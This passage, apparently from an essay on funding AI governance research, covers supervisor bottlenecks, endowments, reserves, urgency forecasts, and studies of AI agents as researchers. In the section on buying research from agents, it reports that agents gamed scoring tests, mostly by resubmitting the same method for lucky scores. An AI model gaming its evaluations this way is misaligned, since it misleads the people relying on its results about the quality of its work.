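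With one newcomer per supervisor, the field could grow by only about 7% a year, and even the steady path would be slightly too fast from the second year. The field has recently grown by roughly 30% a year or more. Institutes may have done this by hiring experienced people, who need little supervision, or by giving each newcomer less supervision. Nobody has published the figures that would show which.

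### What to pay for

Hiring experienced people adds supervisors quickly. If the field, on the fastest path, also hired 20 people a year from nearby professions who could supervise from their second year, it could have about 2,800 researchers by year eight instead of 1,900. That is nearly six more researchers for each of the 160 recruits, counting the recruits themselves. RAND and CSET both grew quickly by hiring people the government had already trained.

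Getting experienced people to change subject is expensive if they don't already want to, as Myers found with NIH scientists. A funder would do better to look for people who are about to change jobs anyway, such as officials leaving the American testing centre or lawyers who have started writing about AI in their spare time. A year's salary while they learn the subject, with a post promised at the end, might be enough. These recruits will bring their old profession's habits, as RAND's wartime analysts did, so it would be unwise to take them all from one discipline. The field still needs beginners, because experienced recruits will retire sooner.

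The choice between general support (money an institute can spend as it sees fit) and project funding depends largely on who runs the institute. Project funding would probably have ended RAND's work on strategy before the basing study, or limited that study to the question the Air Force had asked. Project grants also tend not to cover managers and operations staff, whom AI governance institutes struggle to hire. However, FHI had plenty of freedom over its research and still mishandled its relations with its university.

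General support therefore seems best for institutes whose directors have already shown good judgement. Project grants suit questions with a deadline, and the genome project's ethics programme used them well to study cystic fibrosis testing.

An endowment makes a post permanent, but at a 5% draw, endowing one researcher at $216,000 a year takes about $4.3 million. A funder that spent the same sum down over ten years, earning 5% on the balance, could pay 2.6 researchers for the decade. Endowments make most sense for a few senior researchers, because newcomers depend on senior colleagues and their departure does the most damage.

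Ford paid for the Harvard arms control centre for four years before helping to endow it, so it could judge the centre's work first. That order seems sensible for AI governance too, although Wallsten's proposed institute would start raising its endowment in its first year. For most other posts, a funder could give grants of five to ten years and decide on renewal at least two years before they end, so that staff have time to find other work if the funder leaves. When a host promises to keep paying for a post, the contract should make that promise enforceable, which Ford's agreement with Cornell apparently did not do.

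A funder most needs a reserve after rapid growth. The NIH had none, so when its budget stopped growing it had to choose which researchers would get less money. In 2006 it cut continuing grants by 2.35% and used the savings for researchers new to the system, who still received fewer awards than in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen report that the number of principal investigators in the NIH's own laboratories fell by 9%.

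A reserve like the one Freeman and Van Reenen proposed would be affordable in AI governance. One year's pay and costs for the 285 people added in the surge would come to $62 million, less than 5% of what the field would spend over the eight years. The reserve should not be in AI companies' shares, because a fall in their price is the most likely reason for donors to cut back. The institutes should also hold the money in advance, because the FTX Future Fund's promises were worth little once FTX failed.

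One argument for a single institution is that supervisors are scarce. If the 100 supervisors were spread evenly over the 33 governance and research organisations in the 2025 count, each would have about three, and a newcomer could lose their only adviser when one person changed jobs. But a single institution can fail for reasons unrelated to its research, as FHI did when Oxford froze its hiring. A few institutes with perhaps ten supervisors each, in different countries and with different kinds of host, would be a reasonable compromise. They would also need different funders, or one foundation could close them all by changing its mind.

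A funder should support lasting posts before more fellowships. The steady path opens only 98 posts in its first year and 184 in its eighth, far fewer than the several hundred people who now finish governance fellowships each year. Many graduates will find useful work in government or companies, but another general fellowship would mostly add to the number of people competing for research posts. A funder could instead pay institutes to keep their best fellows for two or three years, which would also give more of them time to become supervisors. Fellowships for managers, and for lawyers or officials changing career, are exceptions because these people are scarce.

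### The case for spending fast

Most of the history favours gradual growth, but AI governance may face a deadline that biomedical research did not. If AI systems become able to improve themselves and governments have to decide within months whether to restrict them, researchers who finish their training in 2032 could not help with a decision made before then.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments in AI research, and found that their ability to do this with little computing power had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Putting this rate into the AI Futures Model, a published forecasting model, moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

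There is also demand for the research. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools, including governance tools, for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's cofounders, according to *DW11's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. If governments took up the request, they would need people who could design such tools quickly.

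Spending too fast also does less harm in AI governance than it did in biomedicine. A surge might waste several hundred million dollars and disappoint some able people, but most of them could go back to law or economics. Spending too slowly might leave governments without good advice in a crisis, so a donor who thinks a crisis before 2030 is fairly likely can reasonably accept a lot of waste.

The forecast is shaky, though. Jaffe and Sherburn call it a naive extrapolation because their tasks ran on a single chip and could be scored quickly and reliably, unlike most research at AI companies. They also found that the quality of the models' final results doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no acceleration. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early evidence from another benchmark.

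Even if the forecast is right, hiring beginners quickly would not help much. A surge starting in 2027 would provide about 1,435 researcher-years by the end of 2028, 25% more than the 1,147 on the steady path. But much of the extra time would come from people still learning the job, and supervisors would lose time teaching them. None of the newcomers could supervise before 2031.

Urgency is therefore a better argument for helping good researchers do more than for rapidly expanding training. A funder could hire assistants and editors for them, relieve them of fundraising, or pay experienced outsiders to work on a particular question for a year. None of this takes long to arrange, and most of it is easy to stop if AI develops more slowly than expected. It makes sense to spend quickly on this kind of support and more steadily on training.

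### Buying research from AI agents

AI agents don't need years of training, and one institute can use thousands of them without raising the price for others. If they could do AI governance research well, a funder could expand that research almost immediately.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the most encouraging result. They set AI agents to fix ten faults in small AI models, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief or making a false statement despite having learned the correct answer. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. They shared their results with one another. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not seen, and on models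 up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea made no difference.

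Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The result is still impressive, but it depends on good tests. Someone had already worked out how to measure each fault, so the agents could try many methods and keep whichever scored best. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that such work is suitable for delegation, but people still have to decide what is worth measuring.

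AI governance has few scores of this kind. An agent could check whether a company published the reports its safety policy promised, or estimate a risk under a hundred different assumptions. No test can show within 30 minutes whether an inspection system would deter a government from violating a treaty. Agents can also game the tests that exist. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a lucky score. Cheating would be harder to spot in a policy paper, because nobody could rerun it.

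Jaffe and Sherburn tested the ability to choose which experiments to run and interpret the results, a skill closer to judgement. They gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems, and a separate AI agent wrote all the code. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time to match the best expert on each problem (2.3 times the efficiency, range 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert.

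The models had a clear score to aim at here too. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from two earlier models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency roughly halved, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. That comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because the experts had seen the rule. Most AI governance researchers work without a scoring rule.

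None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did any of the human solutions, so this is little evidence on whether people are more inventive. A more worrying difference was that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance, whereas the best experts first measured how much results varied between runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. In governance, a model with the same habit might draw too strong a conclusion from one country's experience with a new law.

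Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can judge which research is worth doing, the ability a funder would most like to buy. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate proposals written by an AI model, then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs. The ratings yielded 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers clearly preferred one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Most of the other models did about as well as chance.

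Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both are among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the order of the models means little. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Human judgement was not very reliable either. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed only an estimated 53% of the time. After discussion, and counting only strongly held opinions, agreement rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by also dropping pairs with similar scores. Experts would probably agree even less about governance proposals than about these proposals for experiments, because they also disagree about politics. A foundation that relies on one reviewer per proposal may be choosing almost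 at random among the decent ones.

Other studies of research ideas support this. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers scientists published the following year. Blinded expert reviewers rated the AI proposals closest to the human work in presentation and furthest behind in chance of success. Grantmakers should therefore give less weight to good writing now that AI makes it easy to produce. *rTaste* (2026) found that AI agents' experiments were mostly sound, but usually tested the paper the agents had started from or took an obvious next step.

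The best evidence on research like a governance institute's comes from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models Epoch's own tasks, including planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results as they would a colleague's work. The two leading models scored 65% on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the newest, met the standard for an employee.

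AI agents are already worth buying for parts of governance research. They could collect and compare AI laws from many countries, check the arithmetic in published papers, or redo analyses, such as Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk, under other assumptions. At $4 an hour, an agent running all year would cost about $35,000, a sixth of what GovAI spends a year per person. An institute should use agents from more than one company, particularly when it studies a company that makes one of them.

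Somebody has to decide what AI agents should do and check their results, and the people best able to do this are supervisors, who are already scarce. Agents could save supervisors time by reading drafts and answering newcomers' routine questions. If this let each supervisor take three newcomers a year instead of two, the limit in year eight would rise from about 1,900 researchers to 3,300. But checking a hundred AI reports would leave supervisors with less time for newcomers.

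The evidence on agents goes out of date quickly. A donor could set aside money for agents now and review every six months which tasks they can do, without having to predict whether or when they will replace researchers.

### Signs that absorption is failing

Pay is the easiest sign to measure. Institutes could report salaries and headcount by seniority each year, and a funder could compare the salaries with those for similar jobs in law, universities and government. If pay rose 10% more than in those jobs and headcount rose 5%, the supply elasticity would be about 0.5, and doubling the budget would increase the number of researchers by only about a quarter. An average that includes many beginners could hide a bidding war for supervisors, so senior pay needs separate attention. Some rise in pay is useful if it attracts experienced people from outside the field, so it also matters where new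 recruits came from.

A funder should also watch where trainees go. GovAI publishes the share of its alumni who have a longer-term job in the field a year after their fellowship. If other programmes did the same, a fall across all of them would show that they were training people faster than the field was hiring them. Programmes should count a second fellowship separately from a job, so that moving between temporary posts isn't counted as success.

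Growing competition for grants is a poor warning sign because it appears late. Freeman and Van Reenen report that scientists who won a new NIH grant had submitted an average of 1.6 proposals for it in 1997, 1.7 in 2003, at the end of the boom, and 2.1 in 2007. By then, many of the postdocs attracted by the boom were already looking for independent posts. A funder can get an earlier warning by comparing the number of people now in training with the number of lasting posts that institutes expect to open over the next two years.

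Relabelling takes longer to spot. Each year a funder could pick 30 grants at random and compare the recipients' new papers with their earlier ones. If most recipients' papers have changed little except to mention AI, more money will attract more relabelled work.

A funder should also track the share of highly rated proposals that receive money. At the NSF, that share fell from 76% in 1997 to 62% in 2006, so the agency could have spent more without lowering its standards. If nearly every highly rated AI governance proposal won a grant in a given year and money was left over, the funder should put the rest into the reserve. The ratings need to come from at least two reviewers who have discussed the proposal, since the researchers in the TASTE study agreed so little before they talked.
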